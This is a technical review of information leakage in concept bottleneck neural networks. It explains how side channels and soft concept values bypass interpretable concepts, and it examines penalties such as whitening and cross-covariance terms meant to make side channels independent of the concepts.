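# Preventing information leakage around interpretable channels in neural networks

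## Concept channels, side channels and two kinds of leakage

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first estimates a list of properties that people have named in advance, then computes its prediction from those estimates alone. Systems for recognising faces and animals worked this way as early as 2009. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for modern networks, and one of its two test cases was a bird classifier. The classifier estimates from a photograph whether the wing is red, whether the beak is hooked and so on, then predicts the species from these estimates. A birdwatcher who sees that the wing estimate is wrong can correct it and get a new prediction.

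Many later designs add a second path, without named properties, from the photograph to the species. This path usually makes the network more accurate, but it can also carry the wing colour, and then the estimate labelled "red wing" may have little effect on the answer.

### The concept bottleneck

The network computes y = f(g(x)), where x is the photograph. The concept predictor g turns x into a list of concept values ĉ, one number per concept, and the label predictor f turns that list into a species. The layer that holds ĉ is the concept channel. Training requires photographs labeled with both the species y and the true concepts c, and it minimizes two losses. The concept loss measures how far ĉ is from c, and the task loss measures how far the predicted species is from y.

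Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the two losses. In independent training, developers train g to predict the concept labels and f on the true concepts, and join the halves only at test time. In sequential training, they train g first and then train f on g's outputs, including its mistakes. In joint training, they train both halves together by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. When λ is zero, the result is an ordinary network with no concepts in it. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

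The choice of training method affects accuracy. Koh and colleagues used CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no concepts. Their joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training closed most of the gap with the ordinary network because it could adjust the concept values to suit the species task, but this also lets the values drift from what their names mean.

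Concept values can also be soft or hard. A soft value is a probability such as 0.93, or the raw score (the logit) behind it. A hard value is 0 or 1. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes hard models in which the label predictor learns from the true 0/1 concepts and only ever receives 0/1 values. For a new photograph, the model averages the label predictor's output over the possible lists of zeros and ones, weighting each list by its probability under g. A soft model passes the probabilities directly to the label predictor.

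Correcting the wing estimate by hand is a concept intervention, in which someone replaces ĉ for one or more concepts and runs f again. With raw scores, no number obviously means "true", so Koh and colleagues set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values for a present concept and to the 5th for an absent one. They also corrected all the wing-colour concepts together, since a person can judge them all from one look at the bird. Their other dataset, OAI, has 36,369 knee X-rays, which the model grades for arthritis using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. These interventions change a number inside the model, so they don't show what would happen if the bird itself were a different colour.

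### Entropy, mutual information and covariance

Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of wing colour (red or brown) and beak shape (hooked or straight). Wing colour is the only concept with labels.

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y is H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the probabilities p of Y's possible values. Four equally likely species give 2 bits, and an even split between red and brown wings gives 1 bit. If only one bird in ten had red wings, the entropy of wing colour would fall to 0.47 bits, because a guess of "brown" would usually be right.

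Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another: I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). Knowing the wing colour leaves two possible species, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so wing colour and species share 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

Covariance is easier to compute than mutual information, but cruder. It is the average of the product of two numbers minus the product of their averages. Suppose red is coded as 1 and brown as 0, and R is some other number in the network. If R copies the wing colour, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Now suppose R is 0 for every red-winged bird, and +1 or −1 equally often for the brown-winged ones. The covariance is zero because it measures only straight-line relationships, but R still reveals the wing colour for certain, so the mutual information is a full bit.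 Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in practice in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. After removing the correlations from a concept layer, they could still predict each concept from units meant for other concepts. The difference also matters for training penalties, since some reduce covariance and others reduce mutual information.

### Incomplete concept sets and the side channel

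The best possible label predictor that sees only wing colour is right half the time across the four species. The photograph also shows the beak, so it contains one more bit of information about the species than the wing-colour concept does: I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = 1 − 0 = 1. A concept set is incomplete when this quantity is above zero. Havasi and colleagues define a completeness score, I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X), which is 1 for a complete set and ½ in this example.

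*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which a concept set is incomplete whenever H(Y|C) is above zero. The two definitions differ when the photograph doesn't determine the label either. If every bird faces away from the camera, a bit of uncertainty remains once the wing colour is known, but no network could remove it using the picture. A better architecture can recover only information that is in x but missing from c.

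*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete because concept labels cost money and it is hard to list in advance every property a task will need. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) gives a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the rest of the body that concepts describing the biopsy don't cover.

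The common remedy is a side channel. The network becomes y = f(g(x), r(x)), where r(x) is a set of unlabelled numbers. Some designs append these numbers to the concept layer. Others run a separate predictor on the network's internal features and add its output to the concept-based prediction. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys this second group. Havasi and colleagues restrict the side channel to a short list of zeros and ones, which they treat as concepts not yet named. Researchers also call the path a residual, a sidechannel, a sidepath or a bypass.

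Adding a side channel can raise accuracy substantially. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, with its 20 superclasses as the concepts. Each superclass covers five classes, so a perfect concept predictor still leaves a one-in-five guess. A plain bottleneck reached 11% accuracy, or 20% when the researchers supplied the true superclass. With an unrestricted side channel, accuracy rose to 60%. Identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes about 6.6 bits of information. The superclass supplies 4.3 of them, and the side channel can legitimately supply the other 2.3.

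CUB is complete when its concept labels are decided by a vote within each species, but badly incomplete with the original labels for each photograph, so a result on CUB means little unless one knows which labels it used. Individual annotators marked each photograph, and because their marks were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings, for example, every crow is labelled as having black wings. All birds of a species then share one list of concepts, which almost determines the species. Zabounidis and colleagues found that a bottleneck was right 99% of the time when it received the true voted concepts, but only 37% of the time with the original marks. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) got almost the same figure for the original marks, 37.5%, with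 the best of three kinds of classifier. They also found that the voted labels agree with the original marks on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Marcou and colleagues make a deliberately incomplete version of CUB by keeping 22 of the 112 voted concepts.

OAI avoids the voting problem because its concepts belong to individual X-rays, and Zabounidis and colleagues count it as complete. CelebA, a fourth dataset that recurs in this research, contains photographs of celebrities' faces labelled with yes/no attributes such as smiling.

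### Leakage around the channel and within it

In the four-species example, the network can also have a side channel, r(x). If r(x) carries only the beak shape, it shares no information with the wing colour, and the label predictor needs both paths. But the task loss also allows r(x) to carry both beak shape and wing colour, and the label predictor can then predict the species from the side channel alone. This is leakage around the channel, in which concept information travels outside the layer named for the concept.

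The problem appears when someone intervenes on a concept. Suppose a birdwatcher changes "red wing" to "brown wing". The usual procedure, which Verghese and colleagues describe, leaves r(x) unchanged, so the label predictor now receives "brown" from the concept channel and "red" from the side channel. Which one it follows depends on its training. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct connection from input to output would prevent clean interventions for this reason, and they suggested regularising that connection.

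*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a single unlabelled unit encodes the answer and the label predictor uses only that unit. If the label predictor were linear, every weight could be inspected, but the concepts would still explain nothing. Leakage around the channel does not by itself prove that this has happened, because a label predictor may receive the wing colour from both the labelled concept and the side channel and still rely on the labelled concept.

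Information can leak through the concept channel itself, without a second path. Suppose the concept predictor's output for "red wing" also depends on the beak. For red-winged birds it outputs 0.97 if the beak is hooked and 0.91 if it is straight, and for brown-winged birds it outputs 0.03 and 0.09, respectively. All four values round to the correct label, so concept accuracy looks perfect. But the value identifies all four species, which takes 2 bits, while the label accounts for only 1. Setting the value to exactly 1 by hand removes the beak information, so correcting a concept to its true value can make the prediction worse. Koh and colleagues saw this on OAI with a joint model whose λ was only 0.01, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly raised the error.

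An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how much information a soft value can carry. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor on the rest with only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so both concepts were false for every picture. A second network then classified each digit as odd or even using only the two predicted probabilities. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%, because the probabilities also reflected where each picture lay relative to the boundary between "four" and "not four". The concept predictor was not trained on the odd-or-even task, so the leak did not come from joint training.

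Several formulas put a number on this kind of leakage:

- Parisini and colleagues define concepts-task leakage as I(ĉ;Y)/H(Y) − I(c;Y)/H(Y), counted as zero if negative and averaged over concepts. For the doctored wing value it is 2/2 − 1/2 = ½.
- Their interconcept leakage makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts, and asks how much more two predicted values share than the two true values do.
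- Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use I(Y;ĉ|c), the information about the species that the predicted values add once the true concepts are known. For the wing value it is 1 bit.

None of these scores detects leakage around the channel. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the first two for four architectures. An energy-based model, which scores whole combinations of image, concepts and label, showed almost no leakage by these measures, at 0.0017 and 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for a standard bottleneck. Its results were this low because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

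The two kinds of leakage can also occur together. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task from three independent concepts, labelled two of them and left one spare unit for the third. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, and in some runs it carried information about the two labelled ones. The labelled units also carried some information about concepts other than their own. To study leakage around the concept channel on its own, Zabounidis and colleagues feed the true concepts to the label predictor during training and let the task loss adjust the side channel but not the concept predictor. This keeps the concept predictor from learning to encode the label in the concept values.

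The vocabulary is a mess, and the same word can mean opposite things in neighbouring papers.

| Source | Around the channel | Within the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Zabounidis and colleagues | concept-residual leakage | intra-concept leakage |
| Parisini and colleagues | no separate name | concepts-task leakage, interconcept leakage |
| Espinosa Zarlenga | leakage via bypasses and side channels | task leakage, inter-concept leakage |
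| Makonnen and colleagues | no separate name | leakage, in which signals "bypass" the bottleneck |
| Saralajew and colleagues | bypassing the concept scores | information encoded within the scores |

Two other uses of "leakage" can mislead. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" to mean that I(Y;X|C) is above zero. This is incompleteness, a property of the concept set that exists before any training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) counts as leakage any accuracy above what the best predictor could achieve from the true concepts, but exempts models with side channels because they can legitimately exceed that limit.

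The concept embedding model, a popular architecture, is a borderline case. It represents each concept by a vector, computes a visible probability from that vector, and passes the vectors to the label predictor. Parisini and colleagues treat the extra information in the vectors as leakage within the concepts. Debot and Marra class the design as a side-channel model, and Saralajew and colleagues, who could not reconstruct its predictions from the visible scores, say that it partly bypasses those scores. The side-channel view fits better when the question is what a user can see and correct, because the label predictor receives the vectors while the user sees only the probabilities.

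## Why a trained network routes information around its concepts

If the wing colour can reach the label predictor through either the concept channel or a side channel, the task loss is the same whichever path the predictor uses. The path it uses then depends on other factors, which often favour the side channel.

### Two paths with the same information

Suppose the label y equals the wing colour c, which is 1 for red and 0 for brown. The side channel holds r = a·c, a copy of c multiplied by a. A linear label predictor computes ŷ = w₁c + w₂r. Training starts from w₁ = w₂ = 0 and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest.

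Each step changes w₁ in proportion to (y − ŷ)c and w₂ in proportion to (y − ŷ)ac, so w₂ is always a times as large as w₁. The error reaches zero when w₁ + a·w₂ = 1, which gives w₁ = 1/(1 + a²) and w₂ = a/(1 + a²). The side channel then supplies a·w₂ = a²/(1 + a²) of the output. For a = 3 that is 90%.

Now a birdwatcher changes "red" to "brown", but r stays at 3. The output falls from 1 to 0.9, which is still above the cut-off of 0.5, so the model still predicts "red". Even at a = 1, the correction only lowers the output to the cut-off.

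The weights (1, 0), which use the concept alone, also give zero error, but gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach them. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) explains that on a linear problem with squared loss, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, that is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For a = 3, the sum is 0.1 for the 90% solution and 1 for the concept-only solution. A predictor that started at (1, 0) would stay there because its error would already be zero.

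The side channel's exact share of the output depends on the optimiser. According to *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017), other variants of gradient descent may reach a different solution. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales the step for each weight separately, so here w₁ and w₂ would grow at almost the same speed and the side channel would supply 75% of the output.

The side channel's width matters as well as its scale. With k unscaled copies of the concept in the side channel, its share is k/(1 + k), or 95% for 20 copies and 99.8% for 500. Marcou and colleagues compared those two widths on a 22-concept version of CUB. When trained without a loss for interventions, the model with 20 unlabelled units still responded to corrected concepts, but with 500 units its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected. Their design also adjusts the side channel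 after a correction. Concept predictions were about equally good at both widths, so poor concepts don't explain the difference. The effect is in the same direction as in the toy example, but the numbers differ because real side-channel units are not all copies of one concept.

Another limit of the toy example is that scale matters in it only because r is an exact copy. If each path carried something that the other lacked, the squared error would have a single best solution, and tripling r would just divide w₂ by three. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that nonlinear networks lack this protection. They made datasets in which two features each indicated the class, amplified one of them, and compared trained networks with the statistically optimal classifier. Linear models stayed close to the optimum. A single nonlinear hidden layer was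 enough to bias the network towards the amplified feature, and greater depth increased the bias. With enough amplification, networks relied more on that feature even when it was the less reliable of the two. Size had the same effect in pictures, where an image classifier relied on the colour of the larger of two shapes.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyse a related preference using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another. They split the output into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. The error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns components with large eigenvalues first. In their linear analysis, these components also keep more influence after convergence, provided the examples within each cluster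 vary enough. In their setting, the number of training examples that share a feature, not its scale, determines whether it is dominant.

Both papers study shortcuts, which fail on new kinds of data. A side-channel copy of the wing colour, however, is good evidence, so the network can rely mainly on it without losing test accuracy.

Debot and Marra found heavy side-channel use even where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to work from them alone. They also trained two models with linear label predictors on CelebA and inspected the weights for the label "young". The model trained only for accuracy had many of its largest weights on unlabelled units, while the model trained with a penalty on side-channel reliance had them on concepts such as grey hair. Their accuracies were 84.94% and 84.75% respectively, so accuracy provided almost no basis for choosing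 between them.

### Errors in the predicted concepts

So far the concept has been as accurate as the side channel. Suppose instead that the concept predictor gets the wing colour right for 80% of birds and the side channel for 90%, with independent errors. They disagree on 26% of all birds, with the side channel right on 18% and the concept right on 8%. The best rule is therefore to follow the side channel whenever they disagree, so the concept never changes the answer. If a birdwatcher then corrects the concept, the new value is certainly right, but the label predictor still weights it as if it were right only 80% of the time.

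The side channel can easily be more accurate than the concept path because it can take whatever values reduce the task loss, while the concept predictor must also fit the concept annotations. On CUB, the annotations are a poor guide to what a photograph shows. The voted labels agree with the original marks 82% of the time, and Saralajew and colleagues found that this rises only to about 84% when they keep just the marks that annotators were most certain of. The voted labels can include a leg colour that the bird's pose hides, or omit plumage that only one sex has.

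Rounding the concepts adds to the problem, because a wing probability of 0.51 and one of 0.99 both become 1, and an unlabelled unit can carry the confidence that rounding discards. Debot and Marra round at 50% and train the label predictor on the rounded predictions, which makes it more robust to the concept predictor's mistakes. Training on the true concepts, as Zabounidis and colleagues do, avoids teaching the label predictor to discount the concepts, but it then never sees the concept predictor's mistakes during training.

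### Missing information and what travels with it

In the four-species example, the side channel has to carry the beak shape but may carry the whole species. Either option gives zero task loss if the concept is always right, but carrying the whole species gives a lower loss if the concept is sometimes wrong. Neither the task loss nor the concept loss is ever lower when the channel carries only the beak shape. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore treats a bypass as a shared representation that may carry both concept and task information.

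Some overlap exists before training begins. Suppose 80% of hooked-beaked birds have red wings and 80% of straight-beaked birds have brown ones, with both beak shapes equally common. Beak shape and wing colour then share 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits of information, so a side channel that held only beak shape would still reveal something about wing colour.

Mahinpei and colleagues designed their three-concept task in 2021 to test whether a spare unit would learn the missing concept, so that each labelled unit encoded only its own. They drew three independent numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and passed them through nonlinear functions to make seven input features. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the label was whether at least two were. Someone who knows only two of the concepts can determine the label half the time and must guess otherwise, so the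 best possible accuracy is 75%.

They trained three networks jointly and scored each unit by its AUC, the probability that the unit's value is higher for a random positive example than for a random negative one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Network | Missing or third concept, read from the two labelled units | Third concept, read from the third unit |
|---|---|---|
| Three labelled units | 0.64 and 0.66 | 0.9995 |
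| Two labelled units, no spare | 0.75 and 0.74 | no third unit |
| Two labelled units, one spare | 0.68 and 0.69 | 0.4 ± 0.4 |

The network with two labelled units and no spare unit predicted the label almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached 0.875, so the labelled units in the first network must also have carried information about the missing concept.

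Mahinpei and colleagues judged the spare unit unreliable because its AUC for the missing concept was 0.4 ± 0.4, but that reading is probably too pessimistic. An unlabelled unit has no fixed sign, so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because the ranking can be reversed. If the ± is a standard deviation across runs, the typical run was far from 0.5, so the spare unit often did carry the missing concept, sometimes with the sign reversed. The labelled units' scores for the missing concept support this, since they fell most of the way back to the level of the fully labelled network when a spare unit was available. But the spare unit's scores for the two labelled concepts also varied widely, at 0.5 ± 0.2 and 0.5 ± 0.3, so it took up labelled information along with the missing information.

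### A label predictor too simple for the task

A side channel can be necessary even when the concepts contain all the information needed for the task. Debot and Marra give an example with two concepts, c₁ and c₂, and a label that is true when exactly one of them is true (the XOR function). No linear predictor w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b can compute this. It would need b < 0 to output false when neither concept is true, and both w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to output true when only one is. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + b > −b > 0, so the predictor also outputs true when both concepts are true, although the label is false.

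The side channel solves the problem by computing combinations in advance. One unit holds "c₁ and not c₂", another holds "c₂ and not c₁", and the linear layer only has to add them. These units contain only information about the concepts, but the output no longer depends on c₁ itself, so correcting c₁ has no effect.

A different code gives the concepts large weights but still fails when a concept is corrected. Let one unit r hold "c₁ and c₂", and let the output be c₁ + c₂ − 2r. Suppose both concepts are true but the network has missed c₁. Then c₁ = 0, c₂ = 1 and r = 0, so the output is 1 when it should be 0. Correcting c₁ raises the output to 2, further from the right answer, because r still reflects the old mistake.

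Debot and Marra saw the same pattern on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two pictures of handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits, and the task is to add them. Models with linear label predictors were either accurate and wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. This is awkward for interpretability because developers choose linear layers for their readable weights.

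### Joint training and soft concept values

The task loss also acts on the concept channel when developers train both halves jointly. For example, the doctored value for red-winged birds is 0.97 with a hooked beak and 0.91 with a straight one. With the usual logarithmic loss, moving from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the concept loss by −ln 0.91 + ln 0.97 = 0.06, while identifying the beak can reduce the task loss by up to ln 2 = 0.69. At λ = 1, that reduction far outweighs the increase. A higher λ penalizes the gap between the two values more heavily, but a smaller gap can carry the same bit if the label predictor's weights are larger.

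Saralajew and colleagues measured the effect on CUB with a network whose features each cover only a small patch of the photograph. They froze its concept scores and fitted a linear classifier to them. Adding joint training raised that classifier's species accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

In an unfinished experiment posted on an online forum, one researcher examined where in the concept layer the extra information goes. The models started from a network pre-trained on ordinary photographs and learned 109 bird concepts from CUB's original marks, without the vote. Joint models identified about 70% of test birds, and sequential models about 40%. When the researcher replaced the predicted concepts with the labels, joint models fell to about 15% and sequential models to about 30%.

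The extra information was mostly in low-entropy concepts, those that are almost always false or almost always true. The researcher compared each concept's predictions in joint and sequential models and found the largest differences where the labels had the least entropy, though the strength of this correlation varied considerably. Low-entropy concepts probably hold more of the extra information because their units have little else to encode.

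The code was also similar across runs. One joint model's label predictor worked almost as well on another's concept values, even though their concept and label layers started from different random weights. This depended on the shared pre-training, since models trained from scratch did not share a code. More surprisingly, a label predictor from sequential training did better with the concept values of joint models, which it had never received in training. Freezing the label predictor would therefore not stop the concept predictor from passing it extra information.

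Sequential training also leaks information, as the odd-or-even experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues showed. They then replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones, each defined by a random flat cut through the space of images, and again tested odd-or-even prediction. With 100 such concepts, soft values gave 92% accuracy and hard values 78%, compared with 59% and 56% for a single concept. Even meaningless concepts describe the image if there are enough of them. On a synthetic task, squeezing the concept outputs into the range from 0 to 1 reduced the label predictor's accuracy from 95.9% to 89.5%, so the amount of leakage also depends on ordinary design choices.

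### What each cause implies for a remedy

When two paths are equally informative, training has to favour the concept path explicitly. More concept labels don't break the tie, and neither does rescaling the side channel, which still supplies half the output at a = 1. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* favours the concept path by removing the whole side channel at random during training, with probability p. In the wing-colour example, this makes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 the only solution for any p between 0 and 1, because the error must be zero both with and without r. Training the concept path first also works there, but a small penalty on squared weights, which many developers add by default, would slowly move the solution back towards the side channel.

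When the predicted concepts contain errors, any such remedy reduces accuracy. In the 80/90 example, accuracy falls from 90% to 80% if the side channel cannot carry the wing colour. Better concept predictions make this loss smaller. The label predictor also needs training on correct concept values, or it will keep giving a human correction only as much weight as an unreliable prediction.

When the concept set is incomplete, deleting the side channel removes information that the task needs. A penalty should remove only the overlap with the concepts, and even this is difficult when the missing property is correlated with a labelled one. For example, if wing colour is labelled and beak shape is not, a side channel that shares no information with wing colour must either lose part of the beak shape or encode it so that it can be interpreted only together with wing colour.

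The right fix for the XOR problem is a better label predictor. Penalizing concept information in the side channel would remove the combinations of concepts that a linear layer needs, and accuracy would collapse. When Debot and Marra instead improved the rules available to a rule-based label predictor, it added digits almost perfectly while relying almost entirely on the concepts.

For joint training, the direct remedy is to stop the task gradient before it reaches the concept predictor and to round the concept values, as Debot and Marra do. This closes the concept channel to extra information, but that information is still useful for the task and can pass through a side channel if the network has one.

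## Penalties that make the side channel independent of the concepts

A side channel can substitute for the concepts only if it contains information about them. Several research groups therefore try to remove that information during training, making the side channel statistically independent of the concepts, so that someone who saw only the side channel could guess the concepts no better than someone who saw nothing.

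In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) train agents to play a game, using each agent's beliefs about the game as the concepts. They argue that if the side channel also contains those beliefs, the agent may learn to rely entirely on the side channel, and then the belief layer no longer explains what the agent does. In *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) call the shared information concept-residual overlap. They hold that reducing it makes a network depend on its concepts and respond to corrections again, without losing accuracy.

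### Independence without a loss of accuracy

In CIFAR-100, a side channel can be independent of the concepts and still supply all the class information they lack. Identifying one of the 100 classes takes log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. The superclass supplies log₂ 20 = 4.32 of them, which leaves log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits for the side channel.

Suppose someone numbers the five classes of each superclass alphabetically. The fish are then aquarium fish (1), flatfish (2), ray (3), shark (4) and trout (5), and the flowers are orchid (1), poppy (2), rose (3), sunflower (4) and tulip (5). A side channel that outputs only this number supplies exactly the missing 2.32 bits, because the superclass and the number together identify the class. The five numbers are equally common in every superclass, so a 4 is no more likely to come from a fish than from a flower, and the number shares no information with the superclass.

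Corrections also work in this arrangement. If the concept predictor mistakes a shark for a flower, the label predictor receives "flower" and 4 and predicts "sunflower". Once someone corrects the superclass to "fish", it predicts "shark". A single linear layer is enough, because it can give each class one point if the superclass matches and one if the number matches, and only the right class gets two.

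However, nobody could interpret the number without the concept beside it, because training could settle on any numbering, including a different one for each superclass. Independence also restricts only the side channel's output, so earlier layers can still compute the whole class. The network still has to recognise the shark somewhere in those layers to output a 4.

Correlated properties make this harder but still possible. In the earlier example where beak shape and wing colour go together in 80% of birds, the side channel could output whether the bird has the usual pairing (a hooked beak with red wings or a straight beak with brown ones) instead of the beak shape. 80% of birds of each wing colour have the usual pairing, so the output is independent of wing colour. Wing colour and this output together still determine the beak shape, but a mistake about the wings now also causes a mistake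 about the beak.

Whether independence is the right goal depends on what a correction is supposed to change. In *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing*, Andersson, Ismail and colleagues (2026) predict how a particular cell's gene activity would change if it had received a drug. Their concepts include the drug and the broad cell type, and they assume that the unlabelled factors are independent of the concepts. An edit should then change the drug and keep the cell's other factors fixed, which an independent side channel allows.

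Marcou and colleagues want a correction to one concept to update the side channel too. When a birdwatcher corrects one colour, the correction is evidence about the bird's other features, including those without names. Their model treats the concepts and the side channel as jointly Gaussian, so a correction shifts the side channel's mean by Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ times the size of the correction. Here Σ_rc is the covariance between the side channel and the concepts, and Σ_cc is the covariance among the concepts. If Σ_rc is zero, the correction doesn't change the side channel, so they argue that side-channel values should be neither independent of the concepts nor copies of them.

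This is a disagreement about purpose, and the cell-editing and bird-correcting cases probably call for different designs. The remaining methods in this section all aim for independence but differ in how close they can get to it.

### Whitening

Whitening removes all covariances between a layer's values at once and rescales each value to have a variance of 1. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) used it in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* to give concepts their own axes inside an image classifier. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so they could choose the rotation that gave pictures of an airplane, for example, the largest average value along the "airplane" axis. The pictures that defined the concepts could come from a separate dataset.

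Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied whitening to a network with a side channel. The network controlled robots in a game of tag, and its concepts included the other team's strategy and which opponent to chase. They joined the concept values and the side channel into one vector and whitened the whole vector, which removes all covariances between its entries, including those between the concepts and the side channel.

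For each batch of examples, whitening subtracts the averages, computes the covariance matrix Σ and multiplies the values by Σ^(−1/2). Computing that inverse square root exactly is slow on graphics processors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Normalization*, approximate it in steps:

1. Divide Σ by its trace, which is the sum of all the variances, to get Σ_N.
2. Start with P₀ equal to the identity matrix.
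3. Compute P_k = ½(3P_{k−1} − P_{k−1}³ Σ_N), and repeat until k reaches a chosen number T.
4. Divide P_T by the square root of the trace. The result approximates Σ^(−1/2).

The number of steps, T, determines how much of the correlation the whitening removes. If a concept and a side-channel unit each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, two steps reduce the correlation to 0.42 and five steps bring it below 0.01. But if the unit is a near copy of the concept, with a correlation of 0.99, two steps only reduce it to 0.95. This is because the iteration converges more slowly along directions in which the data vary less, and two near copies differ only along a direction with little variance.

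Zabounidis and colleagues suggest T = 2 for the tag game. More steps amplify the random differences between batches, which they found often destabilised training. A setting that keeps training stable therefore removes the least correlation from the closest copies. The network adapts to the whitening as it trains, so these figures describe a single pass, not the correlation at the end of training.

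Another side effect of whitening is that it separates concepts that really do go together. Marcou and colleagues point to breast colour and underparts colour in CUB. In CelebA, beards and moustaches often appear together, and *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that networks represent such pairs along similar directions. Suppose "red breast" and "red underparts" have a correlation of 0.8. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, full whitening replaces the breast value with 1.49 × breast − 0.75 × underparts, so the value no longer measures breast colour alone. A bird that is one standard deviation above average on both scores 0.75 for its breast, while a bird with an equally red breast and average underparts scores 1.49.

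Oguntola and colleagues reject whitening for this reason. They want the concepts to be uncorrelated with the side channel, but they don't restrict how the concepts relate to each other or how the side-channel units relate to each other.

### Cross-covariance penalties

A penalty on the cross-covariance meets that requirement. It takes each concept cᵢ and each side-channel unit rⱼ, computes their covariance over a batch, squares it and adds up the squares:

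L = Σᵢ Σⱼ cov(cᵢ, rⱼ)².

Developers add L to the training loss with some weight. Concept–concept pairs do not appear in it, so beards and moustaches can stay correlated.

This penalty predates concept bottleneck models. *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (Cheung, Bansal and colleagues, 2014) used it in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. For photographs of faces, the compressed code had seven units for labelled expressions, such as anger or surprise, and 793 units without labels. Without the penalty, changing the expression units did not change the reconstructed face, because information about the expression was spread across hundreds of unlabelled units. The researchers wrote of expression "leaking" into these units, and side channels cause the same failure in classifiers. With the penalty, changing the expression units changed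 the expression, and the person remained recognisable.

Width mattered here too, since Cheung and colleagues did not need the penalty with fewer than ten unlabelled units. But training then had much more trouble converging. They judged the faces by eye, so the experiment shows a large effect but does not measure how much information remained.

Zabounidis and colleagues brought a penalty of this type to concept models with side channels in their 2023 benchmark. Their printed formula differs from the one above in two ways, and both leave a loophole. First, it sums only the entries with i ≠ j, which skips the diagonal of the covariance table. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) skips the diagonal because it compares a layer with itself, so the diagonal holds each unit's own variance, which should not be pushed to zero. In a table of concepts against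 side-channel units, entry (1,1) is instead the covariance between the first concept and the first unit, and since the numbering is arbitrary, there is no reason to treat it differently from other entries. Skipping the diagonal lets a network copy concept 1 into unit 1, concept 2 into unit 2 and so on without any penalty. With CIFAR-100's superclasses coded as 20 yes/no values, a side channel of 20 units would have room for all of them.

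The printed formula also omits subtracting the averages, so it penalizes the average product of c and r rather than their covariance. Suppose r is 1 for brown wings and 0 for red ones, while the concept c is 0 for brown and 1 for red. One of them is always zero, so the average product and the penalty are both zero, yet r reveals the wing colour exactly. Their code may well differ from the printed formula. If it doesn't, part of this penalty's weak results in their tests comes from the formula rather than from the idea of decorrelation.

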